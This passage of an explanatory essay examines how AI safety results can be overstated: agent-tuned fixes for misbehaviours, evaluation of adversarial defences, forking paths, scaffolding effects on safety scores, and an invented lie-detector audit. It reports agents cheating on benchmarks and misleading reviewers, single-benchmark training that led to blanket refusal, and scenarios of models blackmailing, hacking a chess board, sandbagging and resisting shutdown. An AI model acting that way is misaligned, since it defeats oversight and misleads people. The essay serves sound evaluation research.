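| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games, from a benchmark already in use |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
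| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who push back over several turns |

The method at the top of the agents' leaderboard did better than no training on all ten hidden benchmarks. This is the study's cleanest result because the researchers chose the method without first looking at its hidden score. The methods also worked on larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals and sometimes came from a different developer. In the audits, the retrained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

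The hidden benchmarks differ a lot in how new they are. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a collection that the agents were already optimising against, which is a much easier test than moving from text puzzles to a model that uses tools. Chen and colleagues also chose each hidden benchmark to test the same cause of the behaviour as the other benchmarks for that behaviour. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems. This is a sensible way to test whether a fix is robust, but a good result on the deception benchmark is no evidence about lying on instruction.

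### How much of the gain reached the audit

Benchmark gains did not reliably predict how much audit scores would improve. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the winning method closed 79% of the gap on the benchmarks, and the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale where 1 is best. On deception, the winner closed 82% of the gap, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the audits showed a much larger improvement on prompt injection than on deception, which a reader would not have expected from the benchmark results alone.

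Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two behaviours:

| Place among the methods that passed | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Moving from the middle to the top reduced the audit score by 0.4 on prompt injection and not at all on deception. This would be expected if the best methods owed their lead to the particular benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues call the pattern an open question, which seems right, because the small models may have been unable to improve further, or gains may continue too slowly to show in only four audited methods.

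The winning scores are also partly luck. Chen and colleagues say that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They don't estimate the bias, but the coin-flipper arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size. Their benchmarks had about 200 examples on average. If 150 equally good methods were each tested on four such benchmarks, with independent errors, the best average would be about five points too high, which is a tenth of the gap for a model that started at 50%. A bias of that size would matter for the 26% on sycophancy, but it can't explain the 82% on deception.

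Being able to revise after seeing a score matters more for the comparison with people. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which there were human ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could do so about 150 times, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

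The retrained models got worse at following instructions, which the agents' main score did not include. Scores on the instruction test fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method failed if it clearly reduced performance on tests of general knowledge, school maths or following instructions, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop on the instruction test had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The first version of the paper claimed that the methods preserved general capability. The revised version says that they "largely" preserved it and drops the word "reliably" from the title.

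In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. The trial was larger in scale than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but it didn't test transfer, because Sonnet 5 was tuning directly on the audit score.

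### When the agents had only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that optimise a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection using only the Open Prompt Injection benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, meaning that on the third the model was more vulnerable to prompt injection than before training.

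The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark that Chen and colleagues had used as the hidden test for prompt injection, according to a chart in the first version. That is almost as much as it closed on the benchmark it was built for. Anyone who checked only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method was general. The shortcuts in the April study passed their out-of-distribution tests in a similar way, although nobody has shown what the two benchmarks here have in common.

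A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark:

| Benchmark the team optimised | Gap closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |

When Chen and colleagues ran each team's winning model on three benchmarks that the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two.

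Using a single benchmark also created an incentive to refuse everything. On StrongREJECT, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for making the model refuse harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught these methods with a separate check on harmless requests, but only because they had anticipated the problem.

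### Why the August methods carried over better

The two studies differ in many ways at once:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learn from a weak model's labels | Reduce a known bad behaviour |
| Target of the search | One dataset | Three to five benchmarks together |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for the test items | A trained model |
| Scored attempts | Unlimited | Roughly 150 per behaviour |
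| New environments | Two other tasks, with retuning, and one large model | A hidden benchmark, an audit and larger models |

Several of the changes in August would make it harder to fit the test. Agents that submit a trained model and never see the test questions can't adjust individual answers. The time limit also restricted how much they could learn from the scores. The rules banned benchmark data and made it cheating to re-run an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. In April, by contrast, the agents had repeatedly picked lucky seeds.

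A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Twenty-six were re-runs of this kind, and most of the others imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its behaviour, and Chen and colleagues reported none as a winner. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

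The single-benchmark experiments are the best evidence about which change mattered, because they changed the number of benchmarks but kept most of the August design. Transfer mostly disappeared, even though the agents still submitted trained models and had the same kind of monitoring. So optimising several benchmarks at once was probably important, and the other precautions were not enough without it. But the experiments covered only two of the ten behaviours, and no similar comparison exists for the other changes.

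The task may explain much of the rest. Weak-to-strong training has no established solution, so the agents had to find something new, and what they found depended on what the student model already knew. The August behaviours already had published remedies. Agents read a survey of these before they started, and most then worked within one established approach. For sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods built on a 2023 technique by training the model on its own answers from before the user applied any pressure. A technique that other researchers have used on other models is more likely to work on a new one, whoever does the tuning.

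The August study also required less transfer. A method passed the hidden test if the retrained model did better than the untrained one on the same kind of behaviour. The April methods had to transfer from judging chat to judging code, and the second method failed. The two studies might have looked more alike if the August agents had needed to find a fix for sycophancy that also reduced power seeking.

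### Defences that held until someone attacked them properly

People produced the same pattern years earlier without AI agents. Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can fool an image classifier. To find them, an attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. In the late 2010s many researchers published defences and reported that their classifiers stayed accurate under the attacks they had tried.

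Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, often unintentionally. For example, one defence compressed or otherwise altered each picture before classifying it, and standard attacks could not compute a gradient through that step. The researchers ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if it left the picture unchanged. This approximation was good enough because the altered picture looked much like the original. Against defences that relied on random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

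The classifiers had been as easy to fool as before, but the attacks in the original papers had failed to find the changes that would fool them. A defence's test environment is the set of attacks its developers try. If they keep adjusting the defence until those attacks fail, the classifier may be secure or may only block those particular attacks, and their own results look the same in both cases.

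After 2018, authors knew they should design attacks specifically against their own defences, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though each defence's authors had attempted such attacks. The researchers chose these defences to teach a method of evaluation, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general, but it does show that knowing about the problem was not enough to solve it. An author who has spent months making a defence work has little reason to spend as long trying to break it. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

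A defence needs a harder transfer test than most methods do, because its new environment includes people who study it and choose whatever works against it. In the August results on jailbreaks and prompt injection, the hidden benchmarks contained attacks written before the fix existed. The audits came closer to this harder test because the auditing model invented its own attacks, but its instructions described the bad behaviour and not the fix. The 67% and 79% are therefore good evidence about attackers who don't know how the model was retrained, but much weaker evidence about attackers who do.

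## Whether unreported choices could have produced the finding

Many findings about AI systems concern behaviour, for example that a model deceives its user under pressure, or that its safety scores hold up when it runs as an agent. The researcher writes the prompts, picks the models and decides what counts as deception. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) points out that nobody can hold back a test set when the experiment is itself the evaluation. A reader has to ask instead how many other reasonable versions of the experiment the researcher could have run, and whether they would have produced the same result.

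These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom. The term comes from psychology, where researchers worked out in the early 2010s how much they can distort findings.

### Four ordinary choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). The students, the data and the statistical test were all real, but a song can't change anyone's date of birth.

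The finding depended on choices the report left out. The researchers tested 34 students with three songs and dropped one of the songs. They asked each student a dozen questions and used one answer, the age of the student's father, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.33). They also checked the results after about every ten students, without deciding in advance when to stop.

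Simmons and colleagues measured the influence of such choices by simulating 15,000 experiments with random numbers, so any effect they found was a false positive. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The simulated researcher tried each version of the analysis and counted the experiment as a success if any version was significant at the 5% level.

| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
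|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The combined false-positive rate is so high because the choices multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four ways of comparing the conditions allow 72 analyses of one experiment. If these were independent, at least one would almost certainly be significant by chance. Because they share much of the same data, together they produce a false positive about as often as 18 independent tests would, which still makes a false finding more likely than not.

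None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right analysis and a natural wish to find a result. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results to decide when to stop collecting data. Many researchers thought this harmless. In the simulations, a researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested again after adding one person to each group, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time.

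### One analysis can be enough

A researcher who ran only one analysis is still open to this criticism, as *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains.

Suppose a researcher expects a language model to lie more when someone threatens to shut it down. In the results, the threatened model lies more on coding tasks but not on writing tasks. Focusing on coding seems sensible, because a lie about code is easier to verify, so the researcher runs a single test on the coding tasks and gets a significant result. But if the difference had appeared on the writing tasks instead, focusing on those would have seemed just as sensible, because prose gives a model more room to mislead. If the threat has no effect, this researcher will report a false positive 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, nearly double the accepted 5%, even though they run only one test.

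A p-value measures how often results at least this strong would turn up by chance if the experiment were repeated. If different data would have led the researcher to a different test, the calculation has to include that test too. Gelman and Loken therefore distinguish between choosing an analysis in advance, choosing it after seeing the data, and trying many and reporting the best. They believe that most researchers do the second and, when criticized, think they are being accused of the third.

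Two of Gelman and Loken's examples, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days and found that women were more likely to wear red or pink when fertile. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and found that fertility affected how women planned to vote, in opposite directions for single and married women. Each choice of days is defensible, and Gelman and Loken accept that the first study's researchers weren't fishing for a result. But with so many defensible choices, a significant result is weak evidence.

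Forking paths matter most when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken say forking paths would not be a huge problem in large, precise studies of large effects. This is relevant to AI research, where a large sample is easy to get but a small change in wording can have a large effect.

### The choices in an AI experiment

Vaccaro lists 31 such choices for experiments on language models and agents, in seven groups:

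| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, randomness settings, limit on the length of answers |
| Software around the model | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, order of the instructions |
| Design | Which tasks and scenarios to include, how many answers to collect |
| Processing of answers | How to extract an answer, what to do with refusals, when to retry |
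| Analysis | Metric, statistical test, exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models and prompts to mention, whether to mention pilot runs |

Psychologists face many of these choices too, but recruiting another group of participants takes weeks and costs money, which limits how many versions they try. Running another version of an AI experiment can take seconds and cost pennies.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know how often language models hide their own mistakes from users. The researcher can choose from 12 reasonable ways to word the prompt, 3 models, 4 settings for the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and 3 rules for deciding what counts as hiding a mistake. These choices allow 12 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 possible studies. The researcher needs only 144 sets of answers to run them all, because all 3 scoring rules can be applied to the same answers.

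Suppose each set has 200 answers, and the true rate of hiding mistakes is 10% whatever the researcher does. By chance alone, the lowest rate among the 144 sets will be about 5% and the highest about 16%. A researcher could publish either figure with all the code and data behind it.

Luck of this kind would disappear if someone collected new answers, but the effect of choices that make a real difference would remain. If one of the 12 prompts leads the models to hide mistakes only 2% of the time, anyone who reruns that prompt will get about 2% again. The result is reproducible but misleading if the other 11 prompts give 15%. Vaccaro makes the same point about publishing code, which lets others repeat the researcher's final choices but doesn't reveal the ones the researcher abandoned.

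In one demonstration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. The demonstration combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

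Not all of that spread comes from arbitrary choices. The decision to exclude outliers is arbitrary, but the size of the anchor may well change how strongly a model anchors, and models may differ from one another. A fair summary of such results might be that some models anchor on some questions. Vaccaro offers the demonstration as an illustration and doesn't claim to settle whether language models anchor. It does show that anyone who wanted to conclude that "language models anchor like people" could have done so.

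### How far safety scores move

The largest direct test of these choices in AI safety is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Developers usually measure safety by sending questions straight to a model, but many people use models inside a scaffold, another word for a harness. Gringras gave six leading models the same questions in four set-ups and scored 60,112 answers:

- Direct: the model answers the question.
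- ReAct: the model can use simple tools, such as a calculator, between steps of reasoning.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them.

The questions came from four tests. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests measures whether it refuses only the harmful ones. In the sycophancy test, the user reveals their own opinion before asking for the model's.

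Averaged over all models and tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The share was almost the same with ReAct (75.1%) and the multi-agent scaffold (75.0%), but fell to 68.6% with map-reduce. Some individual results changed much more than these averages. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19 points but raised them by 8 on the harmful and harmless requests. It made almost no difference to the average sycophancy score, because Claude Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

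A separate experiment with five of the models compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. It added MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (answers that resist the user's view) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
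| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The question format therefore mattered more than two of the three scaffolds did. It also reversed the ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice but trailed it by 60% to 75% in open-ended form. Either model's developer could have chosen the format in which its model won and published an accurate comparison.

Part of the map-reduce effect also came from the question format. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the calls that worked on the parts almost never received the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the map-reduce loss for four of five models but none of it for Llama 4. Making several calls did little harm in itself. When three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers,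 the number of good answers was the same as for direct questioning in multiple choice (772 of 1,100) and nearly the same in open-ended form (837 against 843).

The wording of instructions inside a scaffold also changed the scores. In another experiment, Gringras compared direct answers with three scaffolds that reviewed each answer. All three made the same four calls and differed only in their review instructions. With the mildest wording, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of the direct score in every model. Telling the reviewer to look hard for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2 and 22 points, mostly because the models started answering "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Telling it to look hard for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by up to 19 points.

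Gringras acknowledges an important weakness in the format results. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from lenient judging. This hardly matters to someone reading a published score, because the developer chooses the format and the marking together, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether the models really behave better when they answer freely.

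The marking method greatly affected other results in the study. An early version detected refusals with a list of keywords, although Gringras had planned to use a language model as judge. Switching to the planned judge changed four of the five exploratory findings. For the model DeepSeek, an apparent drop of 14 points became a rise of nearly 4.

### Adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves

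The format results show how a developer could make a model look safer without changing it. A researcher who wants to warn the public about AI could likewise choose a format that makes the model look more dangerous.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they take the risk seriously. They compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused excitement by signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to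 see.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming scenarios can prompt models in a similar way. In one well-known example, a model acting as a company's assistant reads in an email that an employee is having an affair, and blackmails the employee to protect its goal. They report that the researchers who ran the study acknowledge in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the result is a poor guide to how often models would resort to blackmail in less contrived situations. To judge how far the researchers had tuned the scenario, a reader would also need to know how many earlier versions they tried and what the model did in each.

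Scoring rules can exaggerate misbehaviour too. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is strong evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves might be bad play.

A control condition can address several of these problems. When a model told to finish a task at all costs resists an instruction to shut down, it may be protecting itself, or it may be handling two contradictory instructions badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same contradiction in a harmless scenario, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model is inconsistent just as often in the dessert scenario, its resistance to shutdown is not evidence that it was protecting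 itself.

### Possible or frequent

Researchers who build such scenarios often want to show only that a behaviour is possible, and one case is enough for that. In another study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then lied about it to its manager. The researchers called this an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was. Adjusting a scenario until the behaviour appears is a legitimate way to look for such a case, just as testers may adjust a harness until a dangerous ability appears.

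The reply works only if the case shows the behaviour in question. One study of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, showed only that models can do this when researchers instruct or train them to. That is much less worrying than finding that they might decide to do it on their own.

To support a claim about how often a model does something, a researcher has to say which situations the claim covers, draw a sample of them by a fixed rule, settle the scoring beforehand and report every result. Running one blackmail scenario a thousand times gives a precise rate for that scenario but samples only one situation. If a researcher instead draws 300 situations at random and the model blackmails nobody in any of them, the rate across such situations is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no cases in 300 only about 5% of the time.

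Developers can't defend a claim that a model is safe by replying that one example is enough, because that claim is about how often the model behaves badly. A developer who rewrites the prompts until bad behaviour disappears has shown only that the model can behave well.

Many readers will take a demonstration that a behaviour can occur as a statement about how often it occurs, even if the paper includes a caveat. A newspaper may still report that AI models blackmail people, and researchers who know this have some responsibility to publish how often the behaviour disappeared when they changed the scenario.

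### What preregistration fixes

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. This addresses forking paths, because the data can no longer influence the choice of analysis. Vaccaro proposes a template for AI experiments that requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for refusals and retries, and a history of pilot runs. The pilot history matters because a researcher may have tried fifteen prompts and registered the one that gave the expected result.

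Psychology provides some evidence that fixing the plan in advance helps. Gelman and Loken describe a study in which Nosek and colleagues found a large, significant link between political attitudes and visual perception. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a fixed plan and a new sample large enough, by their estimate, to give a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect. They found no significant effect (p = 0.59). Vaccaro also reports that preregistered studies tend to have smaller effects and more null results than others, although this may be partly because researchers choose to preregister different kinds of study.

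The economist John Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need it more, because nothing else limits how many variations a researcher can try. The low cost also helps sceptics, who can test other prompts for a few dollars, but they have to guess which ones to try without knowing which ones failed for the original researcher.

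Preregistration also has a loophole in AI experiments that it mostly lacks in psychology. A psychologist who repeats a pilot study has to recruit new people, so the repeat is a real test. A researcher who pilots a prompt on 300 questions, registers it and then runs the same model on the same questions will get almost the same answers, especially at a temperature of 0, so the registered run confirms nothing. Even careful researchers can make this mistake. For one of the follow-up experiments, Gringras registered a plan to use fresh questions but then used 600 that were already in the main study. Gringras also didn't apply the registered exclusions or run the registered tests, and presents the results as descriptive only.

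A registered plan can still be a bad one. Gringras originally registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports them as a control instead, and a later amendment added a new sycophancy test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a weak link between a test and what it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported claims. Keeping strictly to the original plan would have preserved this mistake. Registration did make the changes visible. Gringras publishes a table of departures from the plan, which includes the keyword scoring that had produced several false findings.

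### What multiverse analysis fixes

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of a study and reports all the results, which researchers often plot in order of size as a specification curve. The analysis shows how much a finding depends on choices that a preregistered study would have fixed at one arbitrary value.

Gringras ran 18 versions of the main analysis, leaving out some tests or models and either counting unreadable answers as unsafe or dropping them. Map-reduce lowered safety significantly in all 18. A wider set varied nine choices, and map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of the 256 versions that included it. The result for the multi-agent scaffold depended much more on these choices. The main analysis found a small but significant drop in safety of 0.8 points, whereas 74% of the versions in the wider set found a significant improvement. A researcher who ran only one of these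 analyses could have confidently reported either a drop or an improvement.

Agreement among the versions is limited evidence because they can all share the same flaw. None of the 18 versions put the missing answer options back into map-reduce, so their agreement couldn't reveal that lost options might explain much of the drop, and it took a new experiment to find that out. The versions also reuse the same answers, so the 18 significant results are not independent confirmations.

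Someone also has to decide which versions are reasonable. Gringras had planned between 1,000 and 2,000 versions and ran 18 and 384, which the paper discloses. A less open researcher could fill the list with minor variations that all give the same result. Vaccaro suggests combining the two remedies by registering the whole set of models, prompts and settings in advance, with a rule for summarising the results. This removes most opportunities for unreported selection, though the researcher still chooses what goes on the list.

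Cost limits this approach for agents. Re-marking saved answers is almost free, and the 144 sets of 200 answers in the invented example would need only 28,800 short replies. But GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's memory features cost about $19,000. At that price, 432 versions would cost about $8 million, so researchers testing long tasks can run only a few versions and should choose them before seeing any results.

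### Why exploration resists both

Neither remedy suits a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. Gelman and Loken write that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. Someone probing a new model for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is in the same position. They read a strange reply, change the scenario to see what caused it, and use the result to decide what to try next. They can't register a hypothesis they haven't thought of, or list every reasonable version of a scenario they are still inventing. If they were forced to, they would find fewer dangerous behaviours.

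Gelman and Loken propose exploring freely and then running a preregistered replication. A researcher studying misbehaviour would first develop a scenario however they liked and report it as an existence proof. They would then write down what they think causes the behaviour, have someone else write new scenarios with and without that cause, decide on the scoring in advance, and run each scenario the same number of times. If the model misbehaves about equally often in both sets, the explanation was wrong, even though the original transcript is real.

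## How to detect hidden tuning in a safety claim

An evaluator who suspects hidden tuning in a safety claim can run seven checks. A log of the work and a fresh choice of settings help show whether the original settings were chosen using information the method should not have. Trying one setting in several environments, sweeping each setting and running a transfer test help show whether the result holds elsewhere. New seeds and negative controls, which repeat the whole procedure where no real effect can exist, help rule out luck and unreported choices.

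| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log of every version tried and every score seen | Records that the researchers kept as they worked | Large searches, dropped failures, early looks at the test | Anything nobody wrote down, and ideas taken from other people's results |
| Choose the settings again using only permitted information | All the candidate versions, and data that users will also have | Oracle selection | Flaws that the permitted data share with the test |
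| Repeat the work with fresh seeds | The code and some computing time | Lucky runs | Settings that suit the environment, which stays the same |
| Sweep each setting | Runs on both sides of the chosen value | Methods that work only in a narrow range | Whether the range moves in another environment |
| Run a negative control | The full procedure, including the selection step | Scores that the procedure would produce anyway | Misleading cues that the control removes along with the real effect |
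| Use one fixed setting across environments | Several environments | Tuning separately for each one | A setting that suits only those environments |
| Run a transfer test | A finished method and an environment nobody consulted | Fitting to the development environments | Shortcuts that also work in the new environment |

The log has to include scores as well as versions, because a researcher who looks at test results every evening is using the test even if they never run a formal search on it. Software should write the log, since people forget failed attempts. Unlike preregistration, a log doesn't require researchers to know in advance what they will try.

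### A lie detector with 95% accuracy

In this invented example, a company claims its detector "identifies a language model's lies with 95% accuracy". The detector uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. After each answer, the company adds a prompt such as "Was that honest?" and the probe turns the activations in one layer of the model into a score. Any answer that scores above a threshold counts as a lie. The company tested the detector on 400 answers to factual questions, half of them honest and half of them lies it had instructed the model to tell. It chose the layer, prompt and threshold using scores on the same 400 answers.

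The company's log shows 480 versions (40 layers times 12 prompts), each with its own best threshold. If every version had a true accuracy of 91% and made its mistakes independently, the best one would score about 95% by luck. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so luck probably contributed less than this, but the log alone isn't enough to tell how much less.

For the **reselection** check, the evaluator chooses the layer, prompt and threshold again using 400 other answers, then tests the best combination once on 400 new ones. That combination scores 92%, with a margin of error of just under three percentage points.

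**Fresh seeds.** The evaluator reruns the language model with new random seeds and trains the probe ten times, each time on a different sample of the model's answers. The probe's scores range from 88% to 93% and average 91%.

As a negative control, the evaluator shuffles the "lie" and "honest" labels, so they no longer show which answers are lies, and repeats the company's original procedure. A fair procedure should score 50%, but the best of 480 independent versions would score between 57% and 58% on 400 answers by chance. Choosing the thresholds on the same answers would add a little more. The evaluator's cleaner procedure scores 50% on the shuffled labels.

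The evaluator then replaces the language model with an untrained copy, which has the same design but random parameters and so holds no information about what is true. The detector still scores 70%, because every lie followed an instruction to lie, and even a random network passes on some trace of its input. Shuffling the labels could not reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the link between the instruction and the label.

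To remove the cue, the evaluator writes a new test. The model must lie about cities and tell the truth about rivers in half of the test, and do the reverse in the other half. A detector can no longer identify the lies from either the instruction or the topic alone. The untrained copy falls to 50%, and the real detector to 84%.

Suppose the scores of honest answers and lies each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the best threshold gives 84% accuracy, it lies one standard deviation from the average of each group. Moving it by half a standard deviation lowers accuracy to 81%, and moving it by a full one lowers accuracy to 74%. Accuracy stays at 80% or better only while the threshold is within about 0.6 standard deviations of the best value.

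**One fixed setting.** The company had also reported good results on sales conversations, but with a different threshold. All the scores in those conversations are one standard deviation higher, perhaps because the model writes more enthusiastically. With the original threshold, the detector catches 98% of the lies but also flags half of the honest answers, so its accuracy is 74%. Resetting the threshold would restore the accuracy to 84%, but a user would need enough labelled sales conversations to find the new value.

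The transfer test uses 300 reports by a coding agent, which another group recorded and nobody at the company has seen. Half of them falsely state that the agent's program passed its tests. The detector, unchanged, scores 58%, with a margin of error of about six points.

| After this step | Accuracy | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 95% | "The best of 480 versions scored 95% on the answers we used to choose it." |
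| Reselection | 92% | "The detector scored 92% on new answers from the same source." |
| Fresh seeds | 91% | "It averages 91% on such answers, with some variation between runs." |
| Negative controls | 84% | "It separates honest answers from lies that we told the model to tell, with 84% accuracy when the instruction doesn't give them away." |
| Fixed threshold, sales conversations | 74% | "Users need labelled examples to set the threshold for each kind of conversation." |
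| Transfer test, coding agent | 58% | "We have little evidence that it works on coding agents." |

A detector that had really learned to recognise lies might have lost only a point or two in the same audit. The audit is useful because it shows the reason for each drop. Luck explains the first few points, a flaw in the test explains the next seven, and the drops in the last two rows come from using the detector in settings unlike the one where the company developed it.

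Even if every check goes well, the figure can be misleading because half of the test answers were lies. If only one answer in a hundred is a lie in practice, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both lies and honest answers, only about one in six of the answers it flags will be lies. With the error rates from the sales conversations, it would be about one in fifty.

A reader can also check which cases the company left out. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels. Developers often responded by excluding items on which human raters disagreed. That is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but users will still meet the borderline cases. If a fifth of real answers are half-truths on which the detector can only guess, a detector that is 84% accurate on clear cases is 77% accurate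 overall.

### Negative controls that exposed a false result

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have run controls like these, with some uncomfortable results. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

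A small neural-network probe was about 97% accurate on real parts of speech and about 93% accurate on the random labels. It could have memorised most of the answers, so its high score was weak evidence that ELMo represented grammar. A simpler linear probe also scored about 97% on the real task but only about 71% on the random labels, so its result is much more convincing. Giving each occurrence of a word a new random label would have missed the problem, because the probe would have had no consistent labels to memorise.

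Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) re-examined contrast-consistent search, a method that uses a model's activations, without labels, to work out which statements are true. Probes that pointed in random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The method did better than that, but a reader who compared its scores with the 50% expected from guessing would have given it far too much credit.

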